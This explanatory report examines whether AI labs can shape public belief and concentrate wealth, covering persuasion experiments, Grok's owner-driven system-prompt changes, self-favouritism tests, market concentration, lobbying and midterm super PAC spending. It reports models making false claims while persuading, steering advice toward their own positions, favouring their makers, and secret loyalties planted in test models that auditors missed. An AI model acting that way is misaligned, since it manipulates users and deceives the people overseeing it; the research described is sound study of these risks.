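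The distinction between refusing to buy and punishing the seller fits the two court rulings fairly well. The measures Lin blocked went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. The label the D.C. Circuit upheld is closer to an ordinary decision about what to allow in military systems, although it also binds contractors and marks the company as a security risk.

Anthropic resisted a government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance. It says the resulting label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. The episode is better evidence of the company's sincerity than any of its essays, because if its safety rules existed only to make money, it would have had a strong reason to drop this one. However, it may have gained some goodwill among customers and staff by resisting.

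Anthropic's rule also fits the critics' premise that protections give their builders control. The company wrote it to protect the public, and it gave a private company a say in what the US military could do. People who fear surveillance may be glad that Anthropic had that power in February 2026. But Anthropic had already loosened its terms once for national security customers, and it could drop the remaining restrictions without asking the Americans they protect.

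## Can AI labs shape what people believe?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what one customer could do with a model, but a lab also decides how its model answers everyone else. That is why Yann LeCun worries about a few companies controlling the flow of information. Critics who call this propaganda treat as one issue how persuasive a model is, how many people it reaches, whether its owner steers its answers, and whether the owner does so for political ends. A persuasive model doesn't change anyone's beliefs if nobody uses it, and a popular model can lean to one side without anyone having planned it. A lab with a persuasive, widely used model has propaganda capacity, meaning that it could shift many people's beliefs in a chosen direction, whether or not it ever does so.

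### How persuasive are the models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's ratings about 12 points further than those of a control group. A month after people talked to an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

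The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The same instruction made the models less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

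*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether AI models can change people's views of candidates rather than policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned several thousand people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. These effects are larger than those usually measured for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates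 made more false claims, although they were told to be truthful.

Newer models are even more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. None of the models refused to argue for the policy. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Part of the chatbots' advantage may be that people spent more time with them, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

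In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions by about 14 points, the canvassers by 6.9, and the debaters by 8.3. AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Whether participants thought their partner had lied to them had almost nothing to do with how many false claims the partner had made.

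Organizations other than AI labs can also build persuasive AI. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop and added a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. Together, they persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political party or a foreign intelligence service could do the same without any lab's permission, but it would lack an audience.

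### From a paid survey to ordinary life

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics and were paid for it. Outside a survey, few people would spend 14 minutes (the median in much of the 2026 study) reading a chatbot's case for a policy they dislike. People also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If that put them on their guard, a covert attempt might work better.

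The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had almost disappeared.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get election information in October. If each of them had one conversation as persuasive as those in the experiment, and every chatbot pushed the same way, the shift in average opinion among all adults would, by a rough calculation, be about 1 point out of 100 immediately afterwards (8% of 12.9) and about 0.15 points several months later. One lab acting alone would have a smaller effect. Still, candidates have won important elections by less than a percentage point, so a push in the last week of a close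 race could matter. Someone who consults a chatbot every day may also be easier to persuade than someone who talks to it once, but no experiment has yet measured that over years.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but most don't use them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources, and 65% never used them for news. Worldwide, about 10% of people get news from a chatbot every week. In South Korea, 14% do, double the share a year earlier, according to *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026).

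People who do ask chatbots about elections give them a lot of influence. Lee notes that among the 8% of American adults in Van Green's figure who ask, 71% used a chatbot to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. That 40% is about 3% of all adults.

Far more people read AI's answers without choosing to consult it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. By this measure, Google probably reaches more people than OpenAI, even though ChatGPT has a billion users. Each summary probably persuades less than the conversations in the experiments did, because it is much shorter.

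Some labs also belong to people or companies that own social networks. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X, where Grok replies to users in public. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google owns YouTube. The owner of a network can promote or bury posts without using a chatbot, so Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have more ways to influence opinion than Anthropic's Dario Amodei has. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) argues that Musk already uses X this way.

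### How an owner can steer the answers

A model first learns from a lot of text and picks up some of the opinions in it, which can give the model a slant that its owner never chose. Fortune (2026) describes research on how Chinese state media get into the data that Western labs train on, and notes that the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any of the labs' models.

The model is then trained further by rewarding answers the lab prefers, often based on written rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in a document called the Model Spec. This stage can change a model a lot. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the gain the researchers expected from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

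Finally, the company adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. Retraining a model takes time and many employees, but one person can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. The company also chooses how the model searches the web and which sources it tends to find.

A model's slant can be hard for users to notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. When researchers asked for arguments on one side or the other, the models argued either side well and showed almost no sign of an opinion of their own. When a user facing a real decision asked for advice on the same questions, all six steered the user towards the model's own position, though by very different amounts. A model could therefore pass a test of balanced argument and still give one-sided advice.

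Omissions are even harder to notice. Lee reports that in a 2026 audit by the non-profit States United, ChatGPT made no factual errors about the elections but, when asked who was running for governor, failed to list the candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anyone. But voters can check a false statement about a candidate more easily than they can notice that a candidate is missing.

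### Grok and its owner

The best evidence that an owner can influence a model's answers comes from Elon Musk's Grok. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, on May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often posted on the subject.

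xAI blamed both episodes on unauthorized changes by employees (The Decoder (2025)). It said the May change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), but did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

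In July, xAI openly told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. The chatbot then called electing more Democrats "detrimental" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Within days it was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed old instructions that had made the bot echo extremist posts by users. The programmer Simon Willison also found that when people asked the new Grok 4 about controversial subjects, it sometimes looked up what Musk had posted before answering (Techdirt). xAI said the model had looked for the company's opinions because it had none of its own, and then changed the instructions. That explanation may well be true. If so, an owner's views can get into a chatbot's answers without anyone ordering it.

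But Musk had trouble getting the politics he wanted. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. In June 2026, the Washington Post still found that every chatbot it tested, including Grok, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

By October 2026 the results had changed, at least on one test. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok named a Democrat or a Republican 1,038 times and chose the Republican in 92% of those answers. GPT did so 1,111 times and chose the Democrat in 97%. The models refused to answer most of the other times. GPT chose the Democrat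 even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)).

OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, but Parikh got similar recommendations from them by making simple changes to the wording.

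Convovo also ran 30 of the races without web search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, which suggests that its preference is mostly in the model itself. Grok refused 27 times and chose a Democrat the other three. Its Republican answers therefore seem to have depended on what it searched for and found, which included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. Training may have given both models a similar lean that xAI then overrode in Grok by other means. That would fit these results, but Convovo can't show that anyone at xAI intended it.

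OpenAI probably didn't plan GPT's lean either. For a study described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models from eight companies. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Eight rival companies, one of them Musk's, seem unlikely to have all chosen the same slant. Shared training data and similar methods are a more likely cause.

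### Do models favour their makers?

A lab has a more obvious motive to slant answers about itself. Tests so far have found some favouritism, most of it small. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than performance scores would justify, a difference that a customer comparing ten products would hardly notice.

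*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. On its scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model always judges its own maker favourably and every other company unfavourably. xAI's models scored 0.15. This is a change from 2025, when Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested.

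In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models how likely it was that today's approach to AI would produce human-level AI by 2035, and changed only the company named in the question. OpenAI's models gave the same answer when the company was OpenAI, and Google's gave a slightly lower figure for Google. Higher figures for a model's own maker appeared among Anthropic's models. That could be loyalty, or the models might have learned from their training text that people expect more of Anthropic.

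Favouritism was strongest in programming. According to *The Quiet Bundling*, when researchers left the choice open, Claude wrote code that relied on Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always used OpenAI's. Codex mostly switched when told that the competitor's product was better, but Claude did not. Each model may simply have more information about its own maker's tools. Whatever the reason, the owner of software built this way will go on to pay the lab, and many programmers accept such code without thinking about the choice.

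None of this measures advice about AI regulation. A small bias there could benefit a lab more than a few product recommendations. It would also be harder to prove, because an opinion about whether the government should license frontier models can't be checked against a performance score.

### Has a lab used its model for propaganda?

No lab has been shown to run a covert influence campaign through its model. Grok is the closest case, but its "white genocide" replies were so clumsy that users noticed within hours, and xAI removed them. A campaign designed to avoid attention might shift advice slightly, on a few questions, for voters in a few places. Outside researchers could miss that, as auditors missed most of the secret loyalties planted in test models, so the lack of proof is only moderately reassuring.

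Political campaigns and their allies used AI to make advertisements for the 2026 US midterms. Labs can forbid their customers to make deceptive videos, and a critic can fairly blame labs for lax enforcement. But the campaigns chose the message and the audience, so the ads provide little evidence about whether labs manipulate opinion.

AI makes persuasion cheaper for campaigns like these, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it could also give the suppliers of AI power over both sides. If every campaign depended on the same few models, a lab could influence the result by deciding which positions its model will argue for. The lab wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and a published safety rule could have the same effect.

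Governments may want to steer models too. Trump has signed an executive order demanding that chatbots be neutral and nonpartisan. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has issued a statement on companies that warp their models' answers for ideological reasons. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, objects that the statement gives only Anthropic as an example of a company that might be tempted to do this, and mentions xAI once, in a footnote about advertising. If officials apply the rule mainly to companies they dislike, labs will have a reason to make their models agree with whoever is in office.

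### What works against a slanted model

The same ability to persuade can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But other researchers have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the operator tells the model to do.

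Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a more ordinary use of AI. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some used an AI guide that drew on the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia, and the rest used whatever source they preferred. Those with the guide became less hostile to the other party and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. The researchers, not an AI lab, chose Ballotpedia as the source, and anyone could check the guide's answers against the site.

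Competition also makes it harder for a lab to shape what people believe. Grok and GPT recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, so a voter who asked both would learn not to trust either. But competing models sometimes make the same mistake. In a Japanese study reported by Shorenstein APARC, five models all overwhelmingly recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held similar positions. A voter who compared them would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation.

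Published rules make steering easier to catch, because outsiders can compare what a company says it wants with how its model behaves. After May 2025, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*), so people could read the July instruction about media bias. But published prompts don't reveal a slant that comes from training, and a company can publish some instructions and withhold others. In October 2026, Convovo found that a request to Grok through the developer interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may just be directions for using the search tool, but only xAI can check.

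## Is AI making a few people and companies richer and more influential?

Only xAI can inspect the hidden instructions in Grok because it owns the model and the computers that run it. Few organizations could afford to build a rival. In the essay *AI's railroad to corruption* (Prospect, November 2026), Zuckerman points out that students could start Facebook in a dormitory, whereas training a frontier model takes hardware and power worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An industry that costs so much to enter tends to have few owners, and critics expect those owners to use their money to gain political influence.

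### Chips, clouds, models and applications

AI reaches its users through four kinds of company. Chip companies design and make the processors. Cloud companies put them in data centres and rent them out. Labs train models on them, and application companies build products with the models.

Chips are the most concentrated level. Nvidia designs most AI processors, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud business. Applications are the easiest level to enter, since a programmer can pay for a model by the token and have a product on sale within weeks. But the labs are moving into applications too. *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's new office tools from November.

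Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 10 × 10², or 1,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) in late November 2026 at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. If nobody else sold AI models, Anthropic would have 54% of the market and OpenAI 46%, and the index would be about 5,000.

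Other companies do sell models, of course, but it is hard to separate Google's income from Gemini, say, from the rest of its business. We can still work out how much all the others would have to earn to bring the index down to 1,800. The easiest case is one where countless tiny companies share the rest of the market, because their squares add almost nothing. Total revenue *T*, in billions of dollars, would then have to satisfy

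10,000 × (81² + 70²) / *T*² = 1,800

which gives a *T* of about 252. The others would need about $101 billion a year between them, more than either leader earns. They would need more still if one of them were large, as Google is. So model development is highly concentrated unless the other developers earn far more than seems likely.

The index has two weaknesses here. It barely counts open-weight models, because people can run them without paying the developer. It also treats each level separately, although Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains Gemini and uses it in its search engine. Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's backers, so a customer who leaves Anthropic for Gemini may still be paying one of Anthropic's investors.

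### What a trillion-dollar valuation means

Parekh's figures put the two leading labs almost level:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion | about $70 billion |
| Value | about $1.2 trillion (public company) | $1.25 trillion (private company) |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion |

A company's stock market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the share price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. Someone who wants an 8% return from a company whose profits will never grow should pay 12.5 times its annual profit. At that price, a company worth $1.2 trillion would need $96 billion in annual profit. Anthropic's revenue, before any expenses, is $81 billion, so its shareholders are betting on a great deal of growth.

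Forecasts like this can change quickly. On November 11 Parekh reported that Anthropic planned to price its shares to value the company at up to $1.4 trillion. Two weeks later it was worth about $200 billion less, although nothing suggests that it had lost many customers. In October OpenAI cut the valuation it was proposing to investors by $150 billion, according to *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026). *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous sale.

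Revenue growth also fell in the third quarter, and executives then reassured investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December.

These falls also shrank the founders' fortunes, which consist mostly of shares. Each 1% of Anthropic was worth about $12 billion on paper in late November, but a founder who tried to sell that much at once would push the price down. Paper wealth is still useful, because a company can pay its staff or buy a competitor with shares, and a founder can borrow against them.

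Ishtiaque reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which seems to conflict with the two profitable quarters the company had reported by September. Both could be true, because a net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash. For instance, a rising share price can increase the recorded cost of a company's past promises to investors. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was presumably under $40 billion, so it is hard to see how the company could have lost twice that much in cash.

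Much of the money that changes hands passes through the labs to other companies. The two labs have committed to buy more than $1.6 trillion of computing power, about 11 years of their current revenue. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) estimates that US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026. That is five times the two labs' annual revenue. A chip maker gets paid when a data centre is built, whether or not the models inside it ever make a profit. If the boom fails, the chip maker will lose orders but keep what it has already earned, while a lab will still owe its suppliers.

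Some of the largest AI fortunes belong to people who sell equipment. This matters to the critics' argument because a company that makes processors neither decides who may use Mythos nor reads anyone's chats.

### From wages to profits

Suppose a company pays someone $50,000 a year to answer customers' questions, and an AI model can do the job for $10,000. If the company switches, the worker loses $50,000 and the lab gains $10,000, much of which it passes on to cloud and chip companies. The employer keeps the other $40,000 until its competitors switch too and falling prices pass some of it to customers. In this example, most of the gain goes to the employer or its customers, and relatively little to the AI industry. Workers who keep their jobs may also lose out, because employers have less reason to give raises to people AI could replace.

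Economists track this with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which is roughly 60% in the United States. American output is more than $30 trillion a year, so if every dollar of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue had replaced a dollar of American wages, the labour share would have fallen by about half a percentage point. If each dollar had replaced five dollars of wages, as in the example, it would have fallen by about 2.5 points.

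The true effect by late 2026 is probably much smaller. Many of the labs' customers are abroad, and much of what they buy helps people do their jobs or does work nobody was paid for before. The employment studies by the Stanford and Anthropic economists found signs of harm mainly among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, who earn only a small part of all wages. Official figures for the labour share can't yet show how large the effect is. The American share had been falling slowly for two decades before ChatGPT, and it also moves with the business cycle, so a fall in 2026 would not by itself point to AI.

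Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, describe another way income could move. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Writers and researchers have been able to earn a living partly because copyright restricts copying and partly because it takes effort to extract what is useful from a mass of text. AI removes much of that effort. Whoever has the most computing power can then profit from other people's articles and discoveries, while the people who produced them earn less and have less reason to produce more. Vincent and colleagues argue that, at the extreme, this could end in a "capital singularity", with wealth and information in the hands of very few owners or even one. They are theorizing about where markets might go and don't measure how far they have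 gone. The mechanism they describe doesn't depend on safety measures, since a lab with no safeguards would learn just as much from a newspaper's archive.

### Lobbyists and lawsuits

Money could buy influence most directly in Washington. For *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up official filings from 11 large technology companies and their trade associations. It found that they spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. In the second quarter, six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

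Most of this money came from companies that were rich before the AI boom. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter, Alphabet (Google's owner) $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, though much of what Meta lobbied for concerned children's safety on social media. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These last three had no federal lobbyists four years earlier, but they are catching up fast. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) found that they spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta still spent the most of the Big Tech companies that quarter, at $5.9 million.

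These lobbying sums are tiny for companies this size. At its November rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1.97 million in about 13 minutes. It could spend a hundred times as much on lobbying with less than a day's sales, so present spending is a poor guide to how much influence the labs could try to buy.

Lobbying totals also leave out personal access. Mark Zuckerberg sits on a White House advisory council on AI with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen. Issue One sees the appointments as a reward for political spending. The public can object to the government taking advice only from people who profit from the industry, even if the government needs advisers who understand it.

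Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, give an example of money prevailing over a local government. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. A court might have ruled against the township, but a place that small can hardly afford to take the case to trial.

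In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that dominant companies in earlier industrial eras influenced the economy while public bodies mostly set the rules. Now, according to Fortunato, a lab's decisions about access and design are starting to work like rules as hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on a few models. Fortunato also thinks large technology companies and populist governments are growing closer because both dislike regulators and courts. That describes some companies fairly well, but not Anthropic, which has asked for more regulation and sued a populist government.

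### What $79 million bought in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political groups that are allowed to spend unlimited money on elections but not to coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that in February Anthropic gave $20 million to a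 related nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. The networks agree on some things, including protections for children, but disagree most sharply over whether states may keep their own AI laws.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

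Both networks then became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated for The Intercept that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The industry's biggest bet on such a race was in South Carolina, where two pro-industry groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

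Public First did little better. In a Florida House race, it spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, though it was a bad year for Republicans and many might have lost anyway.

Win rates are a poor guide to what such groups achieve. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn, so it can claim a long list of winners.

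Some of the donors seem to have noticed that their money could backfire. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, argues that the industry's tycoons held back because their support might hurt candidates more than it helped. These elections are the best evidence so far against the view that AI wealth easily becomes political power, but the money could still influence lawmakers through fear. White thinks that fear gave Fairshake much of its leverage in Congress, and a state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may hesitate to write an AI law. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election.

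### Rivals on the same side?

Schneier and Sanders accept that many objections to data centres are fair, but worry that fighting over buildings distracts people from the AI companies' hope of capturing the value of whole industries, from software to law, medicine and teaching. The market for business software alone is twice the $750 billion that US companies are spending on data centres this year. Schneier and Sanders consider the concentration of wealth and power in these companies the greatest risk AI poses to society. They want states to regulate AI and governments to tax AI computing.

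They also dismiss the contest between Anthropic's and OpenAI's political networks. The two companies are business rivals, they argue, but "fundamentally on the same side politically", because both gain when voters believe AI is so powerful that controlling it matters more than anything else. OpenAI's allies present safety as American dominance with light federal regulation, while Anthropic presents itself as the careful company that can comply with strict rules.

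The theory explains why both labs like to talk about how powerful their models are. It is less convincing about the policies. Whether states may enforce their own AI laws matters to people in New York and California, and donors spent more than $20 million on opposite sides of one primary partly over that question. The theory is also hard to test, because it treats both support for regulation and opposition to it as marketing. Anthropic's costly refusal to drop its limits on military use doesn't look like marketing either. But Schneier and Sanders are right that neither network asks voters whether companies this large should exist.

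### The railroads

Zuckerman, a media scholar, compares AI with the American railroads. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on AI data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of the country's output each year. Between 1870 and 1890, the United States spent 2.24% of its output each year on railroads, more than it spent in similar periods on canals, electricity, highways or the internet.

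Unlike the railroad figure, most of the AI figure is a forecast. But this year's $750 billion in AI spending is already between 2% and 2.5% of US output, which is roughly the railroads' average rate.

Railroads cost so much to build that a few men came to own them. Companies in many industries formed alliances called trusts to charge monopoly prices, and bribed politicians to allow it. The railroad owners also decided where the tracks and stations went, which made some land valuable and other land worthless. Zuckerman expects AI companies to have a similar hidden influence once most people rely on their models to find information. He calls concentrated power likely, though not inevitable.

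Two differences should make today's AI leaders less secure than the railroad owners were. A farmer whose town had one railroad had to pay what it charged, but a company can switch from Claude to GPT or Gemini fairly quickly. Track also lasts for decades, whereas a data centre's chips are out of date within a few years, so a lab has to keep raising money to stay ahead.

A crash wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely, however. Overbuilding contributed to the financial panic of 1893 and bankrupted many railroads, which bankers such as J. P. Morgan then reorganized into larger systems. If AI shares keep falling, the labs that depend on investors will struggle first, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon could pay for AI out of their other profits and buy what is left of those labs.

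Zuckerman notes that Americans took decades to respond with reforms such as the secret ballot and the ballot initiative, which lets citizens vote on laws directly. The votes against data centres in November suggest people may act sooner this time.

### What everyone else gets

The labs can answer that most of the benefit goes to their users. Parekh notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day and that most of them pay nothing. Revenue figures don't include what someone gains from getting help with a tax form or a sick child. Prices for paying customers are falling too. Anthropic cut the price of its restricted model by about two-thirds in eight months. In Parekh's comparison, Anthropic's and OpenAI's most expensive models both cost $40 at the top rate, and he gave the labs' best models identical scores for ability. Open-weight models are a few months behind, which limits what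 any lab can charge for its older models.

Schneier and Sanders add that people may not need giant data centres for long. Chinese labs are making strong models smaller and cheaper to run, and some already work on phones. If that continues, the data centre boom could end like the rush to lay fibre optic cable around 2000, when investors lost fortunes and the public got cheap internet access. Vincent and colleagues are less hopeful about open models, because making money from them still takes capital.

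The labs' share prices are hard to reconcile with this reassuring picture. If competition keeps prices close to costs, the labs will struggle to earn the profits their investors expect. To earn them, they would have to sell far more than they do now or face weaker competition. A critic can therefore treat Anthropic's $1.2 trillion valuation as a bet by investors that the company will become much bigger or much harder to compete with.

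### Does any of this wealth come from the protections?

The critics' argument requires that the protections help make AI companies rich or keep them rich, not just that the companies are getting rich.

The protections seem to earn AI labs little directly. Anthropic subsidized its roughly 200 Glasswing partners, and each would have to pay about $4 million a year to supply even 1% of Anthropic's present revenue. Checks on users cost money to run, and so do the OpenAI Foundation's grants. World ID might become a large business, but it belongs to a different company. Nvidia has grown rich without any of these protections, as we would expect if the wealth came from demand for AI.

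The protections could still help a lab indirectly by giving it a reputation for caution, which may lead a hospital or bank to choose it. But customers pay for reliability in most industries, and that isn't usually seen as a power grab. Anthropic's limits on distillation and on helping people build frontier models are more suspicious, since they could slow competitors down directly. So far, these limits haven't stopped open-weight developers from keeping pace. OpenAI, whose allies campaign for lighter rules, is worth about as much as Anthropic.

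AI labs may come to profit from security requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Copyright and cloud computing have little to do with protecting the public. But both labs now sell models for cyber defence, and demand for them grows as AI gets better at cyberattacks. If governments required such tools, or approved only a few suppliers, a lab would earn money from a danger its own research had helped create.

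## Who can hold the AI labs to account?

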